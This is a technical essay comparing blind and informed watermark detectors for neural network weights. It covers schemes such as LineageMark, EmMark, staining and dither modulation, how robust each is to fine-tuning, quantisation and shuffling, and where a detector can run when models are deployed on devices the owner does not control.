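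Before editing a model, LineageMark runs sample text through it to find directions that matter to the output and change little under compression. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, this takes 734 seconds, compared with 42 seconds for the embedding. As the paper describes the procedure, however, the analysis doesn't affect which weights are kept. It gives each row of a matrix one score, and the software multiplies the size of each weight by its row's score and keeps the top 75% of weights in each row. Because every weight in a row has the same score, these are the largest weights with or without the analysis, so an owner could apparently skip it.

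Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking*, also edit finished weights, by adding a secret sequence of numbers, but their detector is informed, like EmMark's. It starts by subtracting a stored model from the suspect. (Their formula subtracts the marked copy, which would cancel the watermark, so they presumably mean the original.)

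### LineageMark's test results

Zhang and colleagues tested LineageMark on three OPT language models with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They took each model through three rounds of fine-tuning on medical, legal or mathematical text, updating all the weights each time, and added four 32-bit watermarks along the way. The detector recovered every bit of every watermark at every stage. With medical text, the smallest model's average score on three general tests fell from 47.5% at the start to 47.3% at the end.

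They put EmMark through the same process on the smallest model. After the first round of fine-tuning, its detector recovered 44% to 53% of the bits, no better than chance. EmMark's detector can use the original model, but it checks for a specific change in individual weights, and fine-tuning changes those weights too. LineageMark adds up many weights for each bit, so small random changes largely cancel out.

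Stronger changes do damage LineageMark's signatures:

| Change to the marked model | Bits recovered out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Quantisation to 8 bits | 32 |
| Quantisation to 4 bits | at least 29 |
| Removal of a random 40% of weights | 32 |
| Removal of a random 60% of weights | 27 to 32 |
| Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ | 32 |
| Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ | 29 |
| Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 10⁻² | 25 |

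The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. The main experiments used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is fairly low, but a rate of 10⁻² would probably ruin a language model. The watermarks also survived five fine-tuning methods that train only a few parameters, but this is a much easier test because those methods leave most of the model's weights unchanged.

The quantisation results are relevant to the translator company, but it would have to add this watermark before quantising the model. A change of 0.0004 to a weight that is already an integer disappears in the rounding. If the company marks the full-precision model first, the small changes push some weights over a rounding boundary during quantisation, and the sum for each bit should shift by about the right amount on average.

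Zhang and colleagues accept a watermark if at least 75% of its bits match, or 24 out of 32. Random bits would pass this test 0.35% of the time. The detector accepted one of 200 wrong keys, or 0.5%, which fits the predicted rate. That rate is too high for a company with 10,000 customers, because about 35 of its customers' keys would match an unmarked model by chance. A longer signature solves this. LineageMark also carried 512 bits without error, and at that length a 75% match is 11 standard deviations above chance.

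The verifier needs the key, the claimed signature, a few settings and the suspect model's weights. Reading the signature took 8 seconds for the smallest model and 39 seconds for the largest.

Both LineageMark and Uchida's scheme are vulnerable to shuffling, though neither paper tests it. LineageMark's key refers to rows and columns, so a thief who reorders them moves the weights out of their groups. Uchida's averaging protects against reordering the filters in the marked layer, but reordering the filters in the previous layer reorders the numbers in w. A verifier with only the key cannot undo the shuffle, because that takes the original model. Uchida and colleagues acknowledge that changes to a network's structure could make their watermark undetectable.

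### Adding a neuron that recognises one image

Shuffling doesn't change the network's response to a secret input, so a detector can avoid this problem by checking that response. In *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) insert a neuron that responds strongly to one image and to almost nothing else. They call this staining. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds a constant called the bias and, in many networks, outputs zero if the result is negative.

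The owner stains a finished model in three steps:

1. Choose a layer and draw a random direction v, a list of numbers with one entry for each of the neuron's inputs, scaled to a length of 1.
2. Adjust the pixels of an image until the layer's inputs φ(x) line up with v as strongly as possible. The result is the trigger image x*.
3. Replace the neuron that has the smallest weights. The new neuron's weights are v multiplied by (Δ − δ) / (v · φ(x*)), and its bias is δ.

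Δ is the response the owner wants for the trigger image, and δ is a negative number that keeps the neuron's output at 0 for other images. Suppose v · φ(x*) is 50, Δ is 10 and δ is −10. The new weights are then 0.4v. The trigger image produces 0.4 × 50 − 10 = 10. An ordinary photograph for which v · φ(x) is 3 produces 0.4 × 3 − 10 = −8.8, which the network turns into 0. The new neuron therefore affects the next layer only when the input is the trigger image.

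To check a suspect model, the verifier runs the trigger image through it and reads the neuron's response. The verifier needs the trigger image, the neuron's position, a threshold and access to the model's internal activations, but not the original model or any training data. If a thief has shuffled the layer, the verifier can look for the response in all the layer's neurons, although checking more neurons makes a false match more likely. The owner can also connect the neuron to a chosen answer, which turns the trigger image into a small trigger set.

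### How often an ordinary image triggers the neuron

A layer may have thousands of inputs, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to most others. Sutton and colleagues use this to limit the probability that an ordinary image x will set off a randomly drawn detector. For a threshold t, they prove that

P(v · φ(x) > t) ≤ [Σλ_i / (2(t − ‖μ‖)²)] × [(d − 1)/(d + 1)] × [Γ(d/2) / Γ((d + 1)/2)]²

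where d is the number of inputs, μ is their average over ordinary images, Σλ_i is their total variance, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The threshold has to be larger than ‖μ‖. When d is large, the right-hand side is close to Σλ_i / (d(t − ‖μ‖)²). With 1,000 inputs and a gap t − ‖μ‖ five times the square root of the total variance, the limit is 1 in 25,000.

The owner may not know the mean and variance, so Sutton and colleagues prove a second limit for a detector that is already in place. If n out of m independently chosen test images exceed the threshold, the probability for a new image is at most

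1 − max over ε of [(m − n)/m − ε] × [1 − 2e^(−2mε²)]

This limit is conservative. It is still about 4.3% when none of 2,000 images exceeds the threshold, and lowering it to 0.2% takes around a million images.

Neither limit gives the false positive rate for unmarked models, because both concern ordinary images and the trigger image is far from ordinary. An unmarked model also has different weights in the same position. The owner should therefore also run the trigger image through a range of unmarked models and measure how strongly their neurons respond.

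Sutton and colleagues stained two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and two object-locating models, SSDLite and Faster-RCNN. For each layer they tested, they drew 50 random detectors in the classifiers and 40 in the object-locating models. No ordinary image produced a stronger response than the trigger image. They also stained Swin-b, a transformer-based image model, and its accuracy fell by 0.55% on average.

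### Removing a stain

Fine-tuning should have little effect on a stain if it changes the neuron's response to any image by only a small amount. The first limit still holds if the owner subtracts this amount from the gap t − ‖μ‖. If the change is a tenth of the gap, the limit rises by 23%, and the response to the trigger image falls by at most a tenth of the gap. Sutton and colleagues report that stains survived pruning and that their fine-tuning experiments support the theory, but they give the results only as charts. They did not test quantisation.

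A thief could also run ordinary images through the model, look for a neuron that never responds and delete it. Software that prunes unused neurons might delete it too, even if nobody is looking for a watermark. To prevent this, the owner can add a multiple of v to the weights of a neuron that the model needs, instead of replacing a weak one. The neuron still does its normal work, so deleting it would harm the model.

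With staining, the owner only has to draw a new direction and find a new trigger image to give each customer a different mark. Two customers' directions are unlikely to be similar. The probability that their inner product exceeds θ is less than e^(−dθ²/2), which is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ for d = 1,000 inputs and θ = 0.2.

The translator company would have more trouble finding a trigger that sets off the neuron strongly enough. Software can improve a trigger image gradually by changing its pixels in tiny amounts, but a sentence can change only by whole words or word fragments.

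## How much detection power the original adds

Uchida's scheme and LineageMark both overcome host interference by adding up many weights for each bit. An owner who has the original can subtract the interference instead. One measure of how much the original helps is therefore how many more weights a blind detector needs to reach the same confidence.

### Host interference in numbers

Take a simple mark that carries no message. The key is a secret sequence s of N random signs, each +1 or −1. The owner adds αs to N of the original weights w, which moves each of them up or down by the same small amount α. Whoever takes the model may then fine-tune it, which adds further changes a. The suspect's weights are

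w′ = w + αs + a

A blind detector multiplies each weight by its sign in the key and computes the score

T = (1/√N) Σ s_i w′_i = α√N + (1/√N) Σ s_i w_i + (1/√N) Σ s_i a_i

The first term is the watermark, which adds up because s_i² is always 1. The second is the host interference, most of which cancels because the signs are random. The remainder has standard deviation σ, the same as the weights. The third term also mostly cancels, leaving a remainder with standard deviation σ_a, the same as the later changes. An informed detector computes the score from w′ − w, which removes the second term.

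Suppose σ = 0.02, σ_a = 0.001, α = 0.0004 and N = 10,000. The watermark adds α√N = 0.0004 × 100 = 0.04 to either score. This is 2 standard deviations for the blind detector and 40 for the informed one. A blind threshold low enough to catch half the marked copies would also wrongly flag 2.3% of unmarked models.

Because the watermark's contribution grows with √N while the noise stays the same, either detector can reach 6 standard deviations with enough weights. The blind detector needs 90,000 and the informed detector needs 225. The ratio of these counts is σ²/σ_a², about 400 here, and it shrinks if the thief changes the model more. If the thief also rounds the weights to steps of 0.01, the rounding adds errors with a standard deviation of about 0.003, which lowers the informed score from 40 to 13 and leaves the blind score at about 2.

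Cannons and Moulin (2004) describe the same trade-off in image watermarking, where using the original makes detection most efficient but requires a lot of storage and computation. A large language model has plenty of extra weights. Even the smallest of OPT-2.7B's 192 quantised layers has about 6.5 million weights, enough for more than 70 groups of 90,000.

The informed detector can also mistake unrelated models for marked copies if its threshold is based on σ_a. In an unrelated model, the differences w′ − w have a standard deviation of 0.028 rather than 0.001, so about 42% of unrelated models would exceed a threshold of 0.006, six times σ_a. The owner can prevent this by dividing the score by the measured standard deviation of the differences. The mark itself adds to the spread, so the marked copy then scores 37 instead of 40, but an unrelated model exceeds 6 only about once in a billion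 checks.

The owner can use random keys to check either detector. *ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022) defines the p-value of a detection as the probability that a randomly picked key would score higher than the owner's. The owner can estimate it without knowing σ by running thousands of random sequences on the suspect model.

### Writing on dirty paper

A blind detector doesn't have the original, but the owner does when embedding the mark, and can therefore calculate the host interference first and adjust the mark to compensate. If the target score is 0.12, the mark has to contribute 0.13 when the interference is −0.01, but only 0.09 when it is +0.03. LineageMark does this by moving each projection only as far as necessary.

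Max Costa proved in 1983 how much a sender can gain from such knowledge. TU Berlin's *Writing on Dirty Paper (Costa's Theorem)* compares the problem to writing on stained paper. A writer who sees the stains can write around them, and the reader can then make out the message without being able to tell ink from dirt. In Costa's model the receiver gets

Y = X + S + Z

where X is what the sender adds, S is the interference and Z is later noise. For a watermark, S is the host weights. If X has average power P and the sender ignores S, each number can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + P / (σ² + σ_a²)) bits. A sender who has S in advance can reach

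C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ_a²)

The capacity no longer depends on the host variance σ². With P = α² and the numbers above, the capacity of 10,000 weights rises from about 3 bits to about 1,070. Comesaña, Merhav and Barni (2008), in *Asymptotically Optimum Universal One-Bit Watermarking for Gaussian Covertexts and Gaussian Attacks*, point out that the capacity would be the same if the decoder also knew the interference. Giving the decoder the original would therefore not increase the capacity for sending a message.

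Each message has a large pool of codewords. The sender picks a codeword U close to cS, a scaled-down version of the host S, and adds only the difference X = U − cS. The best value of c is P / (P + σ_a²), or 0.14 in the example. Cancelling S would take far too much power, and in a neural network it would mean erasing the weights.

The theorem assumes that S and Z are Gaussian and independent, that the sender has all of S before starting, that the codes are very long, and that the later noise is simply added. A thief can do more than add noise, and Cohen and Lapidoth found that the capacity is strictly lower than Costa's formula gives if the attacker may do so. This lower capacity does not by itself show that the original would help.

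### Dither modulation in a neural network

Codes that reach Costa's limit are too complex for most practical uses. Dither modulation is a simple approximation, and Li, Tondi and Barni built it into Uchida's scheme in *Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (2020).

Uchida's detector uses only the sign of a projection, whereas dither modulation uses alternating values: multiples of a step Δ stand for 0, the points halfway between them stand for 1, and the detector picks the nearest. If Δ is 4 and a projection of −8 must encode a 1, moving it to −6 is enough, while Uchida's scheme would have to raise it to at least 0. "Spread-transform" means the method rounds a projection of many weights rather than each weight, so small changes to individual weights largely cancel.

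Training cannot follow a sudden jump between 0 and 1, so Li, Tondi and Barni replaced the S-shaped function in Uchida's training loss with a smooth wave:

θ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 sin 10x))

This alternates between nearly 0 and nearly 1 every 0.31. The detector needs the key matrix and this function, but not the original. They compared the two schemes on a CIFAR-10 classifier with an unmarked error rate of 8.73%:

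| Averaged weights in the layer | Signature bits | Wrong bits: dither modulation / Uchida | Classifier error: dither modulation / Uchida |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1,024 | 0% / 0% | 7.63% / 8.90% |
| 576 | 1,200 | 0% / 15.67% | 7.96% / 8.05% |
| 1,152 | 2,400 | 0% / 12.46% | 8.22% / 8.22% |
| 2,304 | 4,800 | 0% / 11.88% | 8.65% / 8.25% |

The comparison is fair to Uchida's scheme, because Li, Tondi and Barni tuned its settings as well. However, their longest signatures are only 17% longer than those Uchida's scheme carried without error, and they tried nothing longer. This gain is far smaller than the one in Costa's formula. One likely reason is that Uchida's training already adapts the weights to the signature, so host interference never fully affected it.

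Dither modulation should be more fragile than Uchida's scheme, since a small change can push a projection into the next stretch, but this made little difference in the tests. Both signatures survived 120 further rounds of training on the same photographs, and both were badly damaged when the network was retrained on traffic signs. With 256 bits in the largest layer, dither modulation made its first errors when 70% of the layer's weights were removed, while Uchida's scheme still made none. However, the classifier's accuracy had already dropped sharply when 30% of the weights were removed.

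Rescaling, which Li, Tondi and Barni did not test, is probably a bigger problem. If a thief increases all the weights in the layer by 4% and compensates elsewhere, a projection of 8 moves by 0.32 and its bit flips. Uchida's scheme uses only the projection's sign, which rescaling doesn't change.

### Deciding whether any mark is present

Costa's theorem concerns a receiver who knows there is a message and has to work out which one. A watermark detector must also reject unmarked models. Furon explains in *A constructive and unifying framework for zero-bit watermarking* that this makes the problem fundamentally different from sending one bit, because no embedder has prepared the unmarked work.

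With the simple score, the owner can adjust the mark to the host so that every marked copy gets the same score, which nearly eliminates misses due to host interference. But the scores of unmarked models still have a standard deviation of 0.02, so the owner can't lower the threshold without accusing more of them.

Comesaña and colleagues describe this geometrically. Their detector measures the angle between the suspect's weights and the key, and reports a mark if the angle is small enough. Unmarked Gaussian weights point in a random direction, so the false positive rate is the share of directions that the detector accepts. No embedding method can change that share. With 10,000 weights and a threshold of six standard deviations, the detector accepts angles up to 86.6°, which is 3.4° short of a right angle.

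A better code can still reduce the sum of the squared changes to the weights. The table below compares this sum for four designs, using the same σ and σ_a as before. Each design has a false positive rate of about one in a billion and misses about 0.13% of marked copies.

| Embedding | Detector | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed mark | Blind | 0.032 |
| Mark adjusted to the host | Blind | 0.016 |
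| Dither modulation, 30 projections | Blind | 0.0007 |
| Fixed mark | Informed | 0.00008 |

In the third design, the owner writes 30 secret bits and the detector requires all of them to match. An unmarked model passes this test with probability 2⁻³⁰. A step of about 0.016 is wide enough to protect the bits from later changes. The blind detector then needs about eight times as much change as the informed one, instead of 400 times.

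Detection theory supports the same conclusion. Merhav and Sabbag, in *Optimal Watermark Embedding and Detection Strategies Under Limited Detection Resources* (2007), proved that as the number of marked samples grows, the miss rate can fall much faster when the embedder uses the host than when it adds a fixed mark. According to Comesaña and colleagues, Liu and Moulin found that quantisation methods such as dither modulation have lower error rates than a fixed mark with a blind detector, but higher error rates than a fixed mark with an informed one. Liu and Moulin's results for quantisation are bounds rather than exact values, so they suggest but do not quite prove that some host interference remains.

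### Putting the weights back in order

Bloom and Miller, in *Informed Detection Revisited*, doubt that dirty-paper theory settles the matter in practice. Their detector for marked video, developed at the research company Sarnoff, used the original to cancel host interference, to cancel later distortions, and to tailor the watermark to what viewers would notice. The theory covers only the first use. They left open whether a blind system could do the other two as well as an informed one.

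Tailored marks and distorted films both have counterparts in neural networks. EmMark tailors its mark to the model by using the original weights to choose positions. A model whose weights a thief has reordered or rescaled is like a distorted film. Most white-box detectors look for weights at fixed positions, as *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!* (2026) notes, and reordering defeats them however strong the mark is.

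To undo a thief's reordering and rescaling of columns, the owner compares each column of the suspect's weights with every column of a reference model, usually by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of two columns divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose the reference has the columns (3, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 4), and the suspect's first column is (0.1, 3.9, 2.1). The similarities are 0.30, 0.999 and 0.47, so this was originally the second column. It is 1.98 times as long as the reference column, so the thief apparently doubled it. The owner can move it back to second place and halve it.

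Real columns have thousands of entries, which makes the match much clearer. With σ = 0.02 and σ_a = 0.001, a column and its altered copy have a similarity of about 0.999, while the similarity between two random columns of 10,000 entries typically differs from 0 by only 0.01.

*Find the Lady* (2023) tested realignment on nine networks. Realignment restored the order completely when the weights were otherwise unchanged. When the weights had also been altered, it recovered more than 96% of the order in the image classifiers, but 66% or less in YOLO-v5n, a model that locates objects. The smallest alteration raised YOLO-v5n's error measure only from 48.7 to 50, so a thief could damage the alignment without ruining the model.

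*Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) looks for the single reordering that best matches two language models' embedding tables as a whole. The result includes a p-value and stays the same if a thief reorders or rescales one of the tables.

Another approach is to compare quantities that do not depend on the order. *SELF* (2025) computes a fingerprint from singular values and eigenvalues, which describe how a matrix stretches its inputs. Reordering changed the fingerprint by only 0.0049. The owner can use this method to recognise a model related to their own, but not to read a customer's signature.

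An owner who has lost the original can probably still undo a reordering by using the marked copy as the reference for realignment, since it has almost the same weights and should work equally well. To measure the false positive rate, the owner should put unmarked models through the same matching step, which favors orderings that resemble the reference and so could raise their scores slightly.

### A watermark based on invariants

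*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* tries to make the mark itself resistant to such changes. It relies on the fact that a thief can multiply a layer's query matrix W_q by another matrix and compensate in the key matrix W_k, but the product W_q W_kᵀ stays the same. The owner marks the embedding table in three steps:

1. Choose t tokens (words or word fragments) and compute the vector a = e W_q W_kᵀ for each, where e is the token's row in the table and the matrices come from the first layer. (The printed formula has an extra factor that would reduce a to a single number.)
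2. Choose 50 other tokens. Shuffle each one's row with a secret permutation, and solve for t of its numbers so that the row's inner product with each of the t vectors is 0.
3. Divide the solved numbers by a constant such as 1,000 to keep them small, undo the shuffle and write the row back.

The detector reverses the division and checks whether the products are still close to 0. For each marked token, it repeats the calculation with random permutations. The token counts as a match if the owner's permutation gives a result among the 20% closest to 0. The detector reports the watermark if at least 30 of the 50 tokens match. Rescaling multiplies all the products by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

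Reordering the columns does affect the scheme, because the secret permutations work only if they are applied to the columns in their original order, so the detector first has to realign the suspect's table with the original. The printed algorithm computes the vectors a before this step, so they would need the same reordering. The scheme is still informed, but the owner has to keep only the original table, the lists of tokens, the secret permutations and the scaling constant, which is much less than the whole model. For Llama3-8B, the table has about 525 million numbers and is roughly 1 gigabyte at 16 bits each, about a fifteenth of the model.

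The mark had almost no effect on quality. With t = 10, Llama3-8B's average score on ten benchmarks was 65.58, compared with 65.56 before marking. All 50 tokens still matched after quantisation to 8 or 4 bits, except in a 4-bit Gemma-2B with individual marks for customers, where 84% did. The paper's success rate of 99.96% after fine-tuning is based on an assumption that each token matches with a probability of 80%, so its measurements are better evidence. Across three models and up to 100,000 training examples, at least 32 of the 50 tokens (64%) matched, which is only just enough for detection.

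The paper also claims resistance to reordering and rescaling, but reports no measurements for either. It relies on *Find the Lady* for the realignment step.

An owner could probably manage with much less reference data. A thousand complete rows of the table would take up about 8 megabytes and give each column a thousand entries to compare, which should be plenty to tell 4,096 columns apart.

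## Choosing a detector for a model on hardware the owner does not control

The translator company's model runs on thousands of devices that the company cannot inspect. This seems to call for a blind detector, because shipping the unmarked original to the same devices would be reckless. The argument has four steps:

1. The check has to run on hardware that the owner does not control.
2. An informed detector needs the original model on that hardware.
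3. Anyone who obtains the original has a working model without a watermark, and can compare it with the marked copy to find out where the watermark is.
4. Therefore the detector has to be blind.

The fourth statement follows from the other three, so the choice of detector depends on whether those are true.

Even if nobody stole the original, putting it on the device would double the storage that the translator's model needs, and every update would have to deliver both versions. The detector can compare the two models one layer at a time to save memory, but it still uses battery power that the translator needs. EmMark's subtraction also requires an original with the same quantisation as the suspect model, so a company that ships 4-bit and 8-bit versions needs two originals for every release. Individual marks for customers don't add to this number if the company makes all the copies from one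 base model, as Fernandez and colleagues do.

### How easily outsiders can read a deployed model

The argument assumes that whoever controls a device can read its contents, and recent studies largely support this. Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, collected 1,137 model files and packages from Apple firmware and two devices. The models do jobs such as filtering text messages and predicting battery use. In 368 of them, or 32%, the learned parameters were readable without decryption.

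The true share could be lower, because the test for readable weights was lenient. In 43 of the 281 weight files it flagged, every number in the sample was the same. The share could also be higher, because the test looked for 32-bit numbers in compiled models and could miss unencrypted weights in smaller formats.

Models in Android apps are no better protected. Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, report that an analysis of over 200,000 apps yielded 16,500 models. With a tool called DeMistify, its developers could reuse the models from 1,250 of the 1,511 apps they tried (83%).

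Encryption protects a model only until the device runs it. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI on mobile phones, explains that an app has to decrypt its model before using it, and someone who controls the phone can then copy the model from memory. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) makes the same point about encryption, although the Android model it examines could be recovered with less effort, by analysing the software without running it.

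Developers can make extraction harder. Huang and colleagues describe DynaMO, which disguises a model's weights. It reduced the share of weights that an extraction tool recovered from 98.76% to 52.52%, but used 28% more memory. They also say that stealing a model is difficult if the developer uses custom encryption or unusual software.

Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge*, advise developers to assume that an attacker with enough resources will extract something from a captured device, whether an encrypted file, usable weights or an imitation of the model. Anyone who holds the device can read its storage, use its debugging connections and measure its power consumption. An original stored on the translator would therefore be about as exposed as the marked copy next to it.

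### What an attacker gains from the original

Someone who has the original, unwatermarked model can use or sell it, so they don't need to remove a watermark. The owner could still recognise it by comparing weights, but couldn't trace it to a customer.

Anyone who has the original model can also use it to find the mark in the marked copy. With EmMark, subtracting the original weights from the marked ones reveals every marked weight. If training has spread the mark over a large part of the model, it is less obvious how much the comparison helps. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) measured this.

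MeMark watermarks spiking neural networks, which suit low-power devices because their neurons are inactive much of the time. Each neuron adds incoming signals to an internal value, the membrane potential, and sends a spike when the potential reaches a threshold. The key consists of a secret input, a list of neurons with a time step for each, and the signature. The owner trains the model so that, on the secret input, each listed neuron's potential at its time step is above the threshold if the signature bit is 1 and below it if the bit is 0. If three neurons have a threshold of 1.0 and potentials of 1.3, 0.6 and 1.1, the detector reads 1, 0, 1.

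This is blind, white-box detection. A key is about 1.6 kilobytes, compared with 862 megabytes for the largest model Riaño and colleagues marked.

That model was SpikeGPT, a language model with 215 million parameters. They made 20 marked copies, each with a different 64-bit signature, and required at least 51 matching bits. All 20 passed, with 55 to 62 matches. They then tried 30,000 random keys on the 20 copies and an unmarked model. None passed, as expected, because a random signature reaches 51 matches only about once in a million tries. All 20 marks also passed after 200 steps of fine-tuning and after quantisation to 8 bits.

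Although the detector doesn't use the original, Riaño and colleagues say that the owner has to keep it secret, along with the key. To test how much this matters, they adapted a public model privately for 400 training steps and then marked it. The attacker could compare the marked copy with one reference model and use the differences to alter a limited share of its parameters. This version carried two signatures, one in the neurons and an optional one in the model's outputs. The results are averages over five keys:

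| Reference model | Parameters altered | Wrong bits in neurons | Wrong bits in outputs | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the attack) | 0% | 11.9% | 0% | 4.428 |
| Public ancestor | 0.1% | 15.6% | 1.9% | 4.496 |
| Public ancestor | 5% | 20.6% | 25.6% | 4.914 |
| Relative trained on the same text | 0.1% | 16.9% | 1.9% | 4.427 |
| Relative trained on the same text | 1% | 24.4% | 11.9% | 4.425 |
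| Relative trained on different text | 0.1% | 16.3% | 1.9% | 4.425 |
| Relative trained on different text | 5% | 27.5% | 26.9% | 4.414 |
| Exact original | 0.1% | 25.0% | 27.5% | 4.430 |
| Exact original | 1% | 28.7% | 41.2% | 4.433 |

Random guessing would get 50% of the watermark's bits wrong. Altering 0.1% of the parameters damaged the watermark far more when the exact original was used as the reference than when the other references were, and the model's loss hardly changed. The exact original differs from the marked copy only by the watermark, while the other references also differ through ordinary training, which makes the watermark harder to isolate.

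The damage is serious, though the mark doesn't disappear. For a 32-bit signature, the length Riaño and colleagues used in most tests of their smaller model, an 11.9% error rate leaves about 28 matching bits. A random signature matches at least that many about once in 100,000 tries. A 25% error rate leaves 24 matching bits, and a random signature matches at least that many about once in 290 tries. That is too often to support an accusation, especially if the company has to compare the file with thousands of customers' signatures.

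However, keeping the original model secret protected the mark less than Riaño and colleagues suggest. An attacker using a relative trained on different text did about as much damage as one using the exact original by altering 50 times as many parameters, and the model's loss even fell slightly. An owner who has added only a little training to a public model therefore can't rely much on keeping the original secret. Riaño and colleagues point out that 400 steps is very little training, and that longer private training should make a public ancestor less useful to an attacker.

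The claim about the danger of the original is therefore sound. But a blind detector's key is also dangerous if leaked, because it identifies the neurons or weights that carry the mark. When Riaño and colleagues revealed part of a key, an attacker could destroy the bits in that part, but not the remaining bits or the separate signature in the outputs. Either leak can lead to the loss of a watermark, but a leaked original also gives the thief an unmarked model.

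### Whether the original has to leave home

An informed detector needs the original model, but the owner can keep the original and have the suspect model sent in. A customer who is suspicious of a file can send it to the translator company, which runs the detector and reports the result.

The customer may need to send only one layer instead of the whole file. The smallest quantised layers of OPT-2.7B have about 6.5 million weights each, or roughly 3.3 megabytes at 4 bits per weight. With EmMark, one such layer carries 40 bits, so a full match has a false positive probability of 9 × 10⁻¹³. By asking for a whole layer, the company also avoids revealing which 40 weights it checks. The check works only if the sender is honest, since a thief could send a layer from another model.

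A company that checks files for others should limit how many each person can submit. Otherwise a thief could keep altering a stolen model and submitting it until the detector no longer recognised it.

If the check has to run elsewhere, the owner can sometimes replace the original model with a short list of each marked weight's position and value. Suppose EmMark changes a weight from 5 to 6. The usual detector subtracts 5 from the suspect's weight and looks for +1, but it could instead store the 6 and check whether the suspect's weight matches. Both comparisons always give the same result, so the bound on false positives still holds.

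This turns EmMark's informed check into a blind one. The list shows exactly where the mark is, so the owner has to guard it like any other key, even though it doesn't contain an unmarked model.

If a thief has shuffled the weights, the verifier can restore their order using the marked copy. This exposes nothing new because customers already have that copy. Riaño and colleagues tested this by shuffling all 128 channels in each layer of a small model, which left 44% of the signature bits wrong. They then ran ordinary inputs through the shuffled model and the marked copy and paired the channels that responded alike. This took 13 seconds and restored every marked neuron to its original position. The method still worked when they had also fine-tuned or pruned the model, with at most 3.1% of the bits wrong.

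Stolen weights may need to be realigned even if the thief has not altered them. Oesch and colleagues discuss a defence in which the device rearranges its weights every time it starts, which makes them harder to reconstruct from measurements of power consumption. Weights copied from such a device would not be in the order the company shipped.

### Where the check has to run

The translator company's marked copies are on outside hardware, but the suspicious file and the detector are both on the engineer's computer. Zhang and Koushanfar designed EmMark for this situation. The claim that the check has to run on outside hardware is therefore the weakest step in the argument.

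Other schemes for widely distributed models make similar assumptions. Fernandez and colleagues expect that a leaked model will reappear in a public forum or that the owner will obtain it through legal channels. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models*, from Lenovo's research division, is meant for models on edge devices, but its detector uses the original embedding table.

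*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) describes a watermark for mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each piece of the input to a few of them. The watermark changes the router's choices when a prompt contains a secret trigger. To read it, the owner runs prompts with the trigger through both the suspect model and the unmarked base model and measures how much their routing differs.

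An owner can obtain a suspect model's weights without access to the customer's hardware if the weights leak, as happened with Mistral's Miqu model. VentureBeat reports that a user posted the files on the model-sharing site Hugging Face around 28 January 2024. Mistral could then download them and run any detector on its own computers.

The case also shows how quickly a leaked model can change. Within days, someone had converted the quantised files to an unquantised version, so the first copy an owner finds may not be in the format the owner shipped.

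The exposure that makes theft easy can also help the owner. If a competitor sells a device with a suspiciously similar translator, the company can buy one and try to read its weights, as far as the law allows. The figures for Apple and Android models suggest this would often succeed. But a thief has a reason to protect the stolen model better than most developers protect theirs. Huang and colleagues note that a thief can encrypt the model or convert it to another software framework.

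An owner must therefore use blind detection when the detector runs on hardware the owner does not control, regardless of where the model runs. The translator company can use informed detection even if it has sold a million devices, as long as it can get the suspect model's weights. Suppose another company keeps its model on its own servers but fears that an employee will steal it. If it wants a model-sharing site to screen every upload for a stolen copy, the site needs a blind detector.

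Some checks have to run on outside hardware. A device may have to decide while offline whether to load a model. A marketplace with thousands of uploads a day may not want to send each one to every model owner. MPAI's *Neural Network Watermarking* lists customers and end-users among the people involved in watermarking, and defines a customer as someone who needs the owner's network to make a product or offer a service. A customer might want to confirm where a model came from before building it into a product, without asking the owner each time.

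### Five places for the detector

The table compares the main arrangements. "Exposed" means that someone other than the owner could obtain it.

| Who runs the check | What the verifier can read | What would be exposed | Detectors that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, at home | The suspect's weights, once the owner has a copy | Nothing new | Informed and blind |
| Customer or marketplace | The weights of the file on offer | The key, or the original if the detector needs it | Blind; informed if the file goes to the owner |
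| The device itself | The weights of the model it is about to run | Everything the detector uses, to whoever controls the device | Blind; informed only if the device can shield the original |
| Appointed expert | The weights that the parties hand over | The key, and possibly the original, to the expert | Informed and blind |
| Owner, through queries only | The suspect's answers, sometimes with probabilities | The test questions, to whoever runs the suspect model | Trigger sets; informed methods that need only outputs |

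The owner first has to find out which row applies. *SEAL* (2025), a watermark for language models, has separate procedures for a leaked model that the owner finds online and for one that the owner can only query. In both cases the detector runs on the owner's premises, so the original can stay there too.

An informed detector can therefore work even if the suspect's weights are out of reach. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* does this by reconstructing the marked copies. The owner keeps the components that make up the different marks and uses them to build a candidate model for each possible customer. The detector finds the candidate whose output probabilities best match the suspect's. It then compares this candidate with the unmarked base model, because one candidate will always match best, even if the suspect comes from another company and carries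 no mark. Neither the base model nor the candidates have to leave the owner's computers.

An owner who uses an appointed expert discloses the secrets to only one person or organisation. *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) calls this private verification. The owner gives a trusted authority a digital signature, the matching public key and the signed text. The authority confirms that the signature is valid, then checks whether the model carries the watermark derived from it. The detector is blind, but the procedure depends on the authority keeping the signature and the watermark pattern secret.

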